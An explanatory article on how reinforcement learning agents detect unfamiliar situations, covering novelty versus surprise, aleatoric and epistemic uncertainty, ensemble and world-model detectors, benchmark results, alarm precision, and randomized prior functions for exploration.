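# Novelty detection, uncertainty and surprise rewards in reinforcement learning agents

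## What novelty, uncertainty, surprise and generalisation mean for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. Training covers only some of the situations an agent will later meet. Research on novelty detection concerns how an agent can recognise that a situation is unlike those it trained on, and research on uncertainty concerns how far its predictions can be trusted there. In related work, researchers reward the agent for surprise itself, hoping that it will explore more and learn faster.

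### Agents, rewards and returns

At each step the agent is in some state, such as the position of every object in a game, and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Since rewards often come late, the agent aims to maximise the return, a sum over the whole episode in which later rewards count for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.999, a reward of 10 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 9.05 to the return. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under the agent's policy. A language model fits the same scheme if the state is the text so far, the action is the next fragment of a word, and the reward is a score for the finished answer.

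Researchers have long tested agents in the same environment they were trained in. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that popular benchmarks such as the Atari games still work this way, and that the resulting policies often fail after slight changes to the environment. They instead use the contextual decision process, a family of environments with a "context" that picks out one of them and stays fixed throughout an episode. In a game, the context is the level. In medicine, it could be the patient, since patients react differently to the same drug. Researchers train the agent on some contexts, then test it on others without letting it learn further.

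### Procgen and the generalisation gap

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A program builds each level from a numerical seed, so the supply of levels is almost endless. In Maze, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. In Heist, the player needs coloured keys to open the locks blocking its way to a gem. In BigFish, the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones, and in Dodgeball it throws balls at enemies in a room whose walls are fatal to touch. The agent sees an image of 64 by 64 pixels and has 15 actions. On the easy setting, it usually trains on 200 fixed levels for 25 million steps and is then tested on levels drawn from the full range, nearly all of them new to it. The hard setting has 500 training levels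 and 200 million steps.

Cobbe and colleagues found that agents overfit badly to small sets of levels. In some games, agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they performed as well on new levels as on old ones. In another experiment, the agents played the levels in one fixed order, as in an old arcade game. Most became competent on the first several levels, but shuffling the order revealed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

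The usual measure of this failure is the generalisation gap, the return on training levels minus the return on levels the agent has never seen:

gap(π) = R(π, training levels) − R(π, unseen levels)

A small generalisation gap does not by itself show that an agent generalises well. On the easy version of Maze, where the maximum score is 10, an agent that cannot see the screen scores about 5. Its gap is roughly zero because it cannot tell old levels from new ones, but the agent is useless. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue for this reason that the gap means little unless training performance is good, which in reinforcement learning it often is not. Kirk and colleagues recommend using the return on unseen levels as the main measure and the gap as a supplement. That seems right, and by that standard a method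 that shrinks the gap only by making the agent worse on its training levels is not an improvement.

### A coin, a new room and a locked door

Novelty is how much a situation differs from those the agent met in training. Machine-learning papers also call novel situations "out of distribution". In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers use the terms anomaly detection, outlier detection and novelty detection for overlapping tasks. They propose separating changes in what the agent observes, such as a smudge on a camera lens, from changes in how the environment works, such as stronger gravity. An unseen Procgen level is novel in a milder sense than either, because it comes from the same generator as the training levels and has a new layout but the same rules.

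Confidence is the probability that an agent's model assigns to its own prediction. A prediction made with high confidence can still be wrong. Surprisal measures how unexpected an outcome is under the model. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that outcome, and it is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An outcome assigned probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an outcome assigned probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits.

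Suppose a delivery robot has worked in one office building for a year and has watched someone flip a fair coin in the lobby thousands of times. The coin is no longer novel, but the robot's model can do no better than assign heads a probability of 50%, so each flip still carries 1 bit of surprisal.

The robot enters a room it has never visited. The room resembles the others in the building, which had a second exit on the far wall, so the model assigns a 95% probability to this room having one there too. The situation is novel, but the model's confidence is high. The surprisal is 0.07 bits if the exit is there and 4.3 bits if it is missing.

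Later the robot reaches a corridor door that has opened on all thousand earlier trips. The model assigns a probability of one in a thousand to the door being locked, and today it is locked. The place is familiar and the model's confidence was high, but the surprisal is about 10 bits.

In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) explain that detecting novelty requires a comparison with memory, while detecting surprise requires a comparison with a prediction. Their example of surprise without novelty is a car door found locked just after its owner pressed the unlock button. *Novelty is not surprise* makes the distinction more exact for models of behaviour. A state's novelty depends on how rarely that state has occurred, while a transition's surprise depends on what the model predicted would follow a particular action in a particular state.

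The new room is the debatable case. Barto and colleagues concede that surprise may always accompany novelty, since an agent that is constantly predicting could not have predicted something it has never met. That depends on what the agent predicts. A new room will violate some prediction if the robot's model predicts every pixel of the next camera image, but it may not be surprising if the model predicts only exits and obstacles. The psychologist D. E. Berlyne, whom Barto and colleagues quote, thought that for an adult animal any new stimulus must resemble many familiar ones. Similarly, a trained agent can generalise only to the extent that new inputs resemble those it has already met.

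Surprisal is also only one measure of surprise. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) sorts 18 definitions into four families. Surprisal belongs to the family that measures the mismatch between prediction and observation. The other three measure the probability that the environment has changed, the mismatch corrected for the agent's confidence, and information gain, which is how far the observation shifts the agent's beliefs. The locked door yields information gain if it leads the robot to revise its beliefs about the building, but hardly any if every possibility the robot was considering made a locked door equally unlikely.

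### Two sources of uncertainty

The coin and an unexplored room can both leave an agent unsure, for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, and no amount of experience removes it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, and more experience would reduce it. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two together, someone who knew the exact probabilities of every outcome would have no epistemic uncertainty, even if several outcomes remained possible. An agent that knows the coin is fair is therefore unsure of the next toss only because the toss is random.

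Now replace it with a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, with even odds between them. The model again gives heads 50%, so its confidence is the same as before, but a single flip settles the matter for good. The standard formula separates the two coins. Let Y be the outcome and J the unknown fact about how the environment works, here the type of coin. Then

H(Y) = H(Y | J) + I(J; Y)

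where H(Y) is the entropy, or average surprisal, of the outcome. The term H(Y | J) is the entropy that would remain if J were known, and it measures aleatoric uncertainty. The term I(J; Y), the mutual information, is how much the outcome would reveal about J, and it measures epistemic uncertainty. For the fair coin the sum is 1 = 1 + 0. For the trick coin it is 1 = 0 + 1. An agent that looks only at its overall confidence cannot tell which coin it has, and so cannot tell whether another flip is worth its time.

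The division is less tidy than the formula suggests, partly because it depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that a coin toss is no longer purely random to anyone who can measure the coin's full physical state. The same ambiguity applies to Procgen. Its games are deterministic once the seed is set, so their designer faces no randomness. But the agent does not know which level it is in, and two levels can look alike and have different values. Jiang and colleagues class the agent's uncertainty as aleatoric, although learning which level it is in would remove it.

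Researchers also disagree about which quantities the words refer to. With the trick coin, only two hypotheses remain, and they contradict each other completely. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof et al., 2025) notes that some researchers define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between models, while others define it by the number of models still plausible. In this example, it would be at its maximum under the first definition and close to its minimum under the second. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes much of the confusion to using two words for more than two distinct quantities.

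A more serious problem for reinforcement learning is that more experience of the same kind may never reduce epistemic uncertainty, as Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Suppose the delivery robot trains only on the ground floor, and whether a door upstairs is open depends on a fact that has no effect on the ground floor. A million more trips downstairs would leave the robot exactly as uncertain about the door, while one look upstairs would remove the uncertainty completely. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from elsewhere can remove. If training includes even rare visits to the door, the uncertainty does shrink, but rarer visits mean that more samples are needed. Similarly, an agent that trains for longer on the same 200 levels may remain about as uncertain about a feature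 that none of them contains.

A novel situation need not be epistemically uncertain. The new room shows this in principle, and there is also evidence for it in practice. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) collects results from supervised learning, where models learn from labelled examples, in which the aleatoric part of the usual decomposition of uncertainty identified unfamiliar inputs better than the epistemic part did. None of these results comes from a reinforcement learning agent, but they are reason enough to measure novelty and uncertainty separately.

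### Two questions, and what counts as an error

Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, expect an agent that lowers its confidence in unfamiliar situations to generalise better. They want an agent's epistemic uncertainty about its predicted reward to be higher in environments very different from the training ones. They predict that an agent that samples its actions according to this uncertainty will do better in new environments than one that samples according to aleatoric uncertainty. They also accept that no agent can generalise to everything, so epistemic uncertainty is partly useful for flagging where performance will fail. An agent could learn to flag its failures without learning to avoid them, or the reverse.

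An agent rewarded for surprise learns to behave differently from one rewarded for correct predictions. A reward for surprise is intrinsic, meaning that it comes from the agent's own predictions or experience and not from the task. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, treat novelty, surprise and information gain as three different intrinsic rewards, because each sends an agent to different places. In the office building, for example, a robot that receives its surprisal as reward collects 1 bit from every flip of the fair coin, for as long as anyone keeps flipping. Researchers call this attraction to noise the noisy TV problem. A robot rewarded for correct predictions does best by going up and down the corridor whose door always opens.

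Much then depends on which predictions count, because "error" has at least three meanings in this literature. It can be an error in predicting the world: the model expected an open door and the door was locked. It can be an error in predicting reward, which many algorithms compute at every step as

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

that is, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. This error has a sign, positive when things go better than expected. The locked door makes it sharply negative if the robot's parcel belongs in the room behind, and leaves it at zero if the robot was only passing. Neuroscientists have met the same ambiguity. Barto and colleagues describe how bursts of activity in dopamine neurons closely match the reward error, and yet sudden lights and sounds that have never accompanied a reward set off the same neurons.

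For a language model, an error is usually a wrong answer to a question, which a grader marks against a known solution. A model can make this kind of error while predicting text well. For example, a popular misconception is easy to predict because so many people have written it down. A model that repeats it with 99% confidence gets the question wrong, even though it predicts the usual wording very well.

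## How an agent can detect an unfamiliar situation

A novelty detector computes a score at every step and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers rarely have examples of the novelty it must catch, so they usually set the threshold from familiar data alone, for instance at a level that only 1% of familiar episodes exceed. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen novel step scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

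### Distance from familiar observations

The simplest detectors use only what the agent observes. One method fits a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ to the training observations and gives a new observation x the score

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations along directions where the training data varied little. If the delivery robot's battery has always stayed within a tenth of a volt of 24, while its position has ranged over the whole building, a deviation of half a volt can raise the score more than one of ten metres. Another method estimates the density of the training observations around x and uses its negative logarithm as the score. Developers can also train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an observation and then reconstructs it, and use the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² as the score. The network was trained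 only on familiar observations, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for detectors of unfamiliar situations, lists a weakness of each of three methods. The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the training data form a roughly elliptical cloud. Density estimates become less accurate as the number of dimensions grows. A powerful autoencoder sometimes reconstructs unfamiliar inputs well too.

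### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same task from different random starting weights, and often on different samples of the data. Plentiful data pull the models towards the same answer, but where data are missing nothing stops them from differing. Their disagreement therefore serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. If K networks estimate the value Q of taking action a in state s, the usual score is the variance of their estimates:

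u(s, a) = (1/K) Σₖ (Qₖ(s, a) − Q̄(s, a))²

where Q̄ is their average. Suppose five networks estimate 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 in one state, and 2, 7, 10, 13 and 18 in another. The average is 10 both times, but the variance is 0.4 in the first state and 29.2 in the second.

An ensemble of policies needs a different formula, because each member outputs a probability for every action. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences between each policy's probabilities and the ensemble's average. The KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), measures how far apart the distributions p and q are, and is zero when they are identical. Their agent chose the picture quality for video streaming, and they compared three signals: disagreement among five policies, disagreement among five value functions, and the novelty of recent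 network speeds. To prevent false alarms from stray readings, they discarded the two ensemble members furthest from the average and required the signal to stay high for several steps in a row. The choice of signal greatly affected the system's performance.

Dropout takes less computation than training many networks. It runs the same input through a single network several times, switching off a random subset of neurons each time, and uses the variance of the outputs to measure uncertainty. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested both methods on an agent that crosses a 12-by-4 grid from a random start on the left to a random goal on the right. In the unfamiliar version, the start was on the right and the goal on the left. Their ensemble was a single network with ten output heads, each trained on its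 own random share of the data. Over 10,000 training episodes, its uncertainty fell on the familiar grid and stayed higher on the mirrored one throughout. With dropout, uncertainty sometimes rose during training, and at times it was higher on the familiar grid than on the mirrored one. One explanation they cite is that the spread produced by basic dropout does not narrow as data accumulates, but a variant that learns its own dropout rates did no better.

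In a follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) added a threshold equal to the average uncertainty on the training data plus one standard deviation. This threshold is loose, since about 16% of familiar steps would exceed it if the uncertainties followed a normal distribution. They measured performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of novel steps caught). On the grid, the ensembles scored between 0.67 and 0.96, and did better the further the start and goal moved from their training positions. The lowest of these scores is unimpressive, because a detector that always raises the alarm also scores 0.67 when half the steps are novel. Dropout scored between 0.02 and 0.74, with no such pattern. In LunarLander, a game about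 landing a spacecraft, dropout never exceeded 0.48, while the best ensemble reached 0.90. That ensemble added a fixed random network to each member's output to act as a prior.

Ensembles do not always detect unfamiliar situations better than other methods. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the physics of two simple control tasks, CartPole and Pendulum, and corrupted the images in the game Pong. When they made the pole in CartPole four times as long, an ensemble averaged an AUROC of 0.88 over five trials. With blurred Pong images, its best trial reached 0.91, against 0.71 for a relative of dropout that switches off individual weights. But on Pendulum, the ensemble's best result on any variant was 0.62, while dropout reached 0.73. The Pendulum agent used a different learning algorithm, which may partly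 explain the difference.

### Comparing a prediction with what happens

A world model is a learned model that predicts what the agent will observe next, given its history and its action. Its prediction error can serve as a novelty score, but this score would also flag every flip of a fair coin. PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), a 2023 detector, avoids this by drawing many predictions from an ensemble and keeping only the smallest error. A coin flip then scores low because some of the samples predicted heads and others tails. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) instead divides the error by the standard deviation that the model predicted. One risk is that a model that becomes less certain in a novel situation will predict a larger standard deviation, which lowers the score.

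Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, designed a detector with no threshold to tune. They built it mainly on DreamerV2, an agent that trains its policy inside a learned world model. At each step, DreamerV2 forms a belief about the current state, a probability distribution over a compact code z, from its history h and the new image x. The detector compares this full belief with three poorer ones, formed from the history alone, from the image alone, and from neither. It raises an alarm when the following inequality fails:

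KL(full ‖ history only) ≤ KL(full ‖ neither) − KL(full ‖ image only)

The left side measures how far the image shifted the belief the agent had formed from its history. Zollicoffer and colleagues call this Bayesian surprise, although the belief is about the current state, not how the environment works. The right side measures how much closer the agent comes to the belief based on both history and image when it uses the image alone than when it has no input. In a familiar situation, the history predicts the state well and the image is easy to interpret, so the left side is small and the right side is large. A novel image tends to raise the left side and lower the right.

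Trained agents played 300 episodes in each altered environment. The experiment measured the delay between the first observable sign of the change and the alarm, and compared this KL bound with two other detectors. PP-Mare measures the pixel difference between the image predicted in advance and the image reconstructed afterwards. RIQN is an older ensemble of prediction models. Both have thresholds, which were tuned for each environment. The table gives the average delay in steps, followed by the AUROC.

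| Environment and change | KL bound | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (Atari), invisible cars | under 0.01; at least 0.99 | 2.3; at least 0.99 | 2.9; 0.94 |
| Boxing (Atari), one-armed boxer | 52.6; 0.71 | 22.5; 0.61 | 347.5; 0.51 |
| Seaquest (Atari), gravity | 45.8; 0.95 | 24.1; 0.88 | 157.3; 0.39 |
| Walker (DeepMind Control), high friction | 5.9; at least 0.99 | 2.0; 0.96 | 13.6; 0.72 |
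| Cartpole (DeepMind Control), slight noise | 24.1; 0.85 | 61.3; 0.60 | 3.7; at least 0.99 |
| Quadruped (DeepMind Control), high damping | 112.9; 0.51 | 52.9; 0.42 | 103.0; 0.49 |

In the unaltered environments, the KL bound raised false alarms at a rate of 1% or less. RIQN's false alarm rate averaged 31% on the Atari games and 28% on the DeepMind Control tasks, which simulate robots and simple machines. Some of its short delays on both sets of tasks may therefore come from raising alarms often, even when nothing has changed. No detector did better than guessing on the quadruped with stiffer joints.

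A detector based on a world model can also flag things that are new only to the agent. In a small grid world, Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent that always walked through a door from left to right, so it had no reason to look at the other side. When the agent later saw that side, the detector flagged it, although the door had not changed. In a test where the real novelty was a goal that no longer worked, the detector's accuracy was 49%. It rose to 91% when they trained the agent from both sides of the map.

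### Why a policy's own entropy gives little warning

An agent may need a separate detector because, as Zollicoffer and colleagues conclude, its policy alone may not reveal that a novel transition has occurred. A policy outputs a probability for each action, so one would expect an agent in an unfamiliar state to spread its probability over many actions, which would raise the policy's entropy. To test this, they plotted the policy's entropy against the world model's surprise at several stages of training, separately for steps that the detector flagged and steps that it did not. Entropy and surprise were only weakly related at every stage.

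The entropy of a policy's action probabilities is not a reliable sign of whether a situation is unfamiliar. Training adjusts the policy only on the states the agent visits, where it shifts probability towards the actions that brought the most reward. The usual objective does not push the policy towards even probabilities in other states. The same network processes familiar and unfamiliar images, and it can easily give a strong preference for one action in response to either. Suppose the delivery robot has learned to turn left at a red fire extinguisher with 97% probability, because the post room lies that way. In a new building, where turning left at the extinguisher leads to a staircase, it may still turn left with 97% probability. The entropy of the choice between left and right is then 0.19 bits in both buildings. Entropy can also be high in familiar situations. If two familiar routes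 are equally short, a well-trained policy may keep choosing between them at random indefinitely.

An agent does not automatically become less confident in a new situation, though some designs assume it does. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a robot that monitors its world model's errors in predicting observations and rewards. The design assumes that the policy is also uncertain about how to act wherever those errors are large. Large errors may still be a good sign that the situation is unfamiliar, but the policy may assign a high probability to one action even then.

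The finding rests on plots for one kind of agent, and some evidence from robots goes against it. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on two vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on models that process images and text. One detector sampled 32 action sequences at each step and used their entropy to predict whether the robot would fail its task. Its area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.31 to 0.98 across six real-world tasks and both models. Entropy therefore helped predict failure in some cases, but its predictions were excellent for one model and poor for the other on the same task.

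### Changes that no single observation shows

A detector that looks at observations one at a time can miss a change in how an agent's actions affect its surroundings until the change leads the agent somewhere unusual. For example, the delivery robot looks the same in a photograph when it has a loose wheel. The fault shows only in a transition, when the robot commands one metre forward and moves 80 centimetres. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in LunarLander. Several identified corrupted observations accurately, but delayed observations and changes in how actions affect the craft remained difficult to detect.

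Some changes hardly show even in a transition. The method DEXTER, which Nasvytis and colleagues introduced, is aimed at these. They trained agents in environments with random noise, then altered the pattern of the noise at some point in the episode while keeping its strength the same. At first each step's noise was independent. After the change it followed

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

with a φ such as 0.95, so that most of one step's error carried over to the next, as it does with a smudge on a lens. Every individual reading remains plausible, and only the sequence gives the change away.

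DEXTER treats the last ten observations as a time series. For each dimension of the observation, it extracts a large set of statistics, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It passes them to an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random and counts how few splits it takes to separate a point from the rest. The anomaly score Aₜ is the average over dimensions. An extended version, DEXTER+C, adds up the evidence over time with a method called CUSUM:

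Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

where Ā is the average score on familiar data. A run of slightly raised scores therefore builds up to an alarm, while a single high score soon fades. They set the threshold so that about 1% of familiar episodes would trigger it.

In the simplest test, where the agent observes only the noise, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.89 when the noise was correlated from one step to the next and 0.83 when the correlation was at a lag of two steps. PEDM's was 0.51 and 0.50. DEXTER+C raised the alarm after 20 and 28 steps, while PEDM with the same CUSUM rule never raised it within the 200-step episode. DEXTER also came first in 28 of 30 tests on control tasks, but its AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.70 when the noise disturbed the dynamics of Reacher, a robot arm.

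The ranking reversed on abrupt faults. When a strong force pushed the cart in Cartpole, PEDM scored 1.0 and detected the fault after about one step, while DEXTER scored 0.56 and DEXTER+C missed it. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both kinds of detector, which a robot would seem to need if it has to notice a smudged lens as well as a collision.

Simple statistics can be enough. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used only the average over an episode and a measure of the episode's similarity to the training data. It matched or beat more complex detectors on standard tests with about 600 times less computation.

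### How accurate detectors are now

The most careful comparison so far is *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). They tested 15 detectors in six environments, from LunarLander to a simulated humanoid, with four kinds of anomaly and ten separately trained policies per environment. Their own detector, ACTI, came first with an AUROC of 0.958. At a threshold that caught 95% of anomalous steps, it also flagged 12.8% of normal ones.

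ACTI uses two models, one that predicts the next state from the current one and one that works backwards. It compares how well each fits the observed transition, then averages the result over 20 steps. The paper recommends a version with only the forward model, which raised alarms sooner and had an AUROC statistically indistinguishable from that of the two-model version. Averaging over 20 steps added 0.04 to the AUROC, while giving the models the agent's action as input added 0.01.

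Some older accuracy figures may be too high, because prediction errors often grow as an episode goes on, even if nothing is wrong. If a test introduces an anomaly partway through and compares later scores with earlier ones, this drift raises the detector's measured accuracy. Mittag and colleagues instead compared each step with the same step of a normal twin run. In their earlier benchmark, this correction cut one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54. Under the older method, 8 of the 15 detectors appeared to find anomalies in runs that contained none. The DEXTER experiments compared steps before and after the change within an episode, so drift may have inflated some of their results.

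*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested whether a detector could recognise unfamiliar conditions before OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model for robots, made its first move. The test used ten simulated tasks, with 500 familiar starts and 1,400 with a changed camera angle, lighting, layout, instruction wording or similar condition. The detector, a simple classifier that uses OpenVLA's internal features, had an AUROC of 0.945. It caught 84.6% of the unfamiliar starts, with 6.2% false alarms. It caught every change of camera angle but only 61% of the changed layouts.

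These figures somewhat overstate the detector's ability, because its training included examples of all seven types of change and only the tasks were new. A detector trained only on familiar starts, which scored each new start by its distance from them, reached 0.818. That score is probably a better estimate of how well a detector would recognize novelty that nobody anticipated.

### What an alarm is worth

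AUROC does not depend on how common novelty is, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose that 1% of steps are novel, and that a detector catches 95% of them and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar steps. Out of 10,000 steps, 100 are novel and 95 of those set off the alarm. The other 9,900 steps produce 495 false alarms. The share of alarms that are true is

95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

so about five alarms in six are false. With ACTI's false-alarm rate of 12.8%, the share falls to 7%. A rate of 1%, the most that the KL bound produced, would raise it to 49% if the bound also caught 95% of novel steps, which its long delays on subtle changes make doubtful.

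Waiting for a second alarm helps if novelty lasts. If errors on successive steps were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.25% while still catching 90% of novel pairs of steps, and 78% of double alarms would be true. In practice, successive steps resemble each other, so a familiar situation that triggers one false alarm is likely to trigger another, and the gain is smaller than this calculation suggests. Each extra step of waiting also delays the response.

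### Novelty without failure, and failure without novelty

Even when an alarm is correct, the agent may still succeed. Of the 1,400 unfamiliar runs that Zhu and colleagues recorded, OpenVLA completed 751, or 54%. It failed 77.5% of the time with a changed camera angle but only 27.5% with a changed layout. A robot that stopped at every correct alarm would have abandoned many tasks it could have finished. Rotman and colleagues argue for measuring disagreement among policies or value functions for the same reason, because the novelty may not matter if the ensemble still agrees on what to do, although that agreement could be mistaken.

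Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict failure itself from the robot's movements and OpenVLA's internal features. Its AUROC rose from 0.69 after 10 actions to 0.85 after 60, but waiting longer left less time to act on the prediction.

Seligmann and colleagues detect failures without needing examples of them by combining two signals. The first is the Mahalanobis distance of the policy's internal features from those of its training data. The second is inconsistency between successive plans. The robot plans several actions ahead, and if its new plans keep contradicting the previous ones, it may be failing. The combined method raises an alarm when either signal does. In simulation, it scored 0.94 on the precision-recall measure for one robot model and 0.72 for the other. The inconsistency signal alone scored slightly higher, at 0.96 and 0.75, but took longer to detect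 the first model's failures.

Such detectors can also generalise badly. According to *SAFECAST* (2026), failure detectors calibrated only on familiar runs may warn late or not at all once conditions change. Seligmann and colleagues' detector can also miss failures in which the features look normal and the plans agree. For example, a robot that confidently stops halfway through its task, or ignores its instructions and smoothly does something else, may set off neither signal.

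## Priors: what an agent assumes where it has no data

When an agent detects an unfamiliar situation, what it should predict or do depends on its prior, which is what it assumes before it has data. Bayesian updating is the standard rule for combining a prior with data, and its result is called the posterior.

### How data replace a prior

Suppose the delivery robot must estimate θ, the average reward for using a particular lift. Its prior for θ is N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each trip pays θ plus random noise with variance 1. After n trips that paid y₁, …, yₙ, the posterior is also normal, with

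mean = (y₁ + … + yₙ) / (1 + n)

variance = 1 / (1 + n)

Before any trips, the variance is 1. After four trips with an average reward of 2, the variance is 0.2 and the mean is 1.6. The prior has the same effect as one extra trip with a reward of 0. A more confident prior, with variance 0.01, would have the effect of a hundred such trips, and the same four trips would raise the mean only to 0.08.

The building also has a second lift, which the robot has never taken. If the robot's prior is that the two lifts are unrelated, the variance for the second stays at 1 however often the robot takes the first. If its prior is that lifts in one building are alike, trips in the first also reduce its uncertainty about the second. A prior therefore determines both what an agent expects in new situations and how far its experience carries over to them.

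### Confidence without an explicit prior

An ordinary neural network has no such formula. Nobody chose its outputs far from the data to express assumptions, so its confidence there is an unintended result of training, as it is for the policies that stay confident in unfamiliar states.

The assumptions a neural network makes by accident about unfamiliar inputs can be bad ones. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studied classifiers built from the most common kind of artificial neuron, the ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces, so far enough out in almost any direction, the gaps between the class scores keep growing at a constant rate. With two classes, a gap of 1 means 73% confidence, and a gap of 10 means 99.995%.

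*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that neural network predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. This constant is close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. In a classifier, the drift usually lowers confidence. It is less reassuring in an ensemble of value networks, because if every member drifts to the same average value, their predictions will agree even where they have no data.

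### Randomized prior functions

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a simple way to give an ensemble an explicit prior. For each member k:

1. Create a network fₖ with random starting weights.
2. Create a second random network pₖ and never train it.
3. Give the member its own version of the data, for example by including each transition with a probability of 50%.
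4. Train fₖ so that the sum fₖ + pₖ fits those data.

The sum is the member's estimate of the value of each action. At the start of an episode, the agent picks one member at random and follows that member's estimates until the episode ends.

The fixed networks solve a problem that arises when an agent has never received a reward. A value network learns to match the target r + γ max Q(s′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If r has always been 0, predicting 0 everywhere fits the data perfectly, and every member of a plain ensemble can learn to do this, even for states the agent has never visited. Training each member on a different sample of the data does not help, since every reward in every sample is 0. The members then all predict values near 0 for the unexplored part of the building, so the ensemble's variance there is close to zero.

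Suppose instead that in a visited room the fixed networks of two members output 0.7 and −0.4. Their trainable networks learn to output −0.7 and 0.4, so that both sums are 0, to match the data. In an unvisited room, the fixed networks output 1.2 and −0.9, and the trainable ones happen to output −0.5 and 0.3, so the members estimate 0.7 and −0.6. They still disagree because the trainable networks have not been trained to cancel the fixed ones there. In an episode where the agent follows the first member, it will head for the unvisited room even if the room is many steps away.

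For linear models with normally distributed noise, Osband and colleagues proved that a version of this procedure draws exact samples from the posterior. The lift shows why. Each member adds its own random noise εᵢ, with variance 1, to every observed reward and draws a fixed prior value p from N(0, 1). It then chooses f to minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ + εᵢ − p − f)² + f²

The solution is

f + p = (Σᵢ (yᵢ + εᵢ) + p) / (1 + n)

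The numerator contains n + 1 independent random terms, each with variance 1. The variance across members is therefore (n + 1)/(n + 1)² = 1/(1 + n), exactly as in the Bayesian formula. The spread of basic dropout, by contrast, does not narrow as data accumulate. For deep networks, the linear proof is only a sanity check, and the evidence for fixed priors comes from experiments.

The main experiment used an N × N grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and drops one row per step while moving left or right. Each move right gives a reward of −0.01/N, and only an agent that moves right every time receives the reward of 1. Every other policy earns zero or less, so an agent that learns from its early experience learns to avoid moving right. Random exploration needs on the order of 2ᴺ episodes, or about 10¹⁸ for N = 60. The 20-member ensemble with fixed priors solved grids up to that size within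 500,000 episodes, and its learning time grew roughly as N³. Bootstrapped ensembles without priors beat random exploration but failed on large grids.

Osband and colleagues also tried pulling each member's weights back towards their random starting values. For linear models this is equivalent to adding a fixed function, but with neural networks it hardly helped. They suggest that a penalty on a huge number of weights gives little control over the few outputs that matter.

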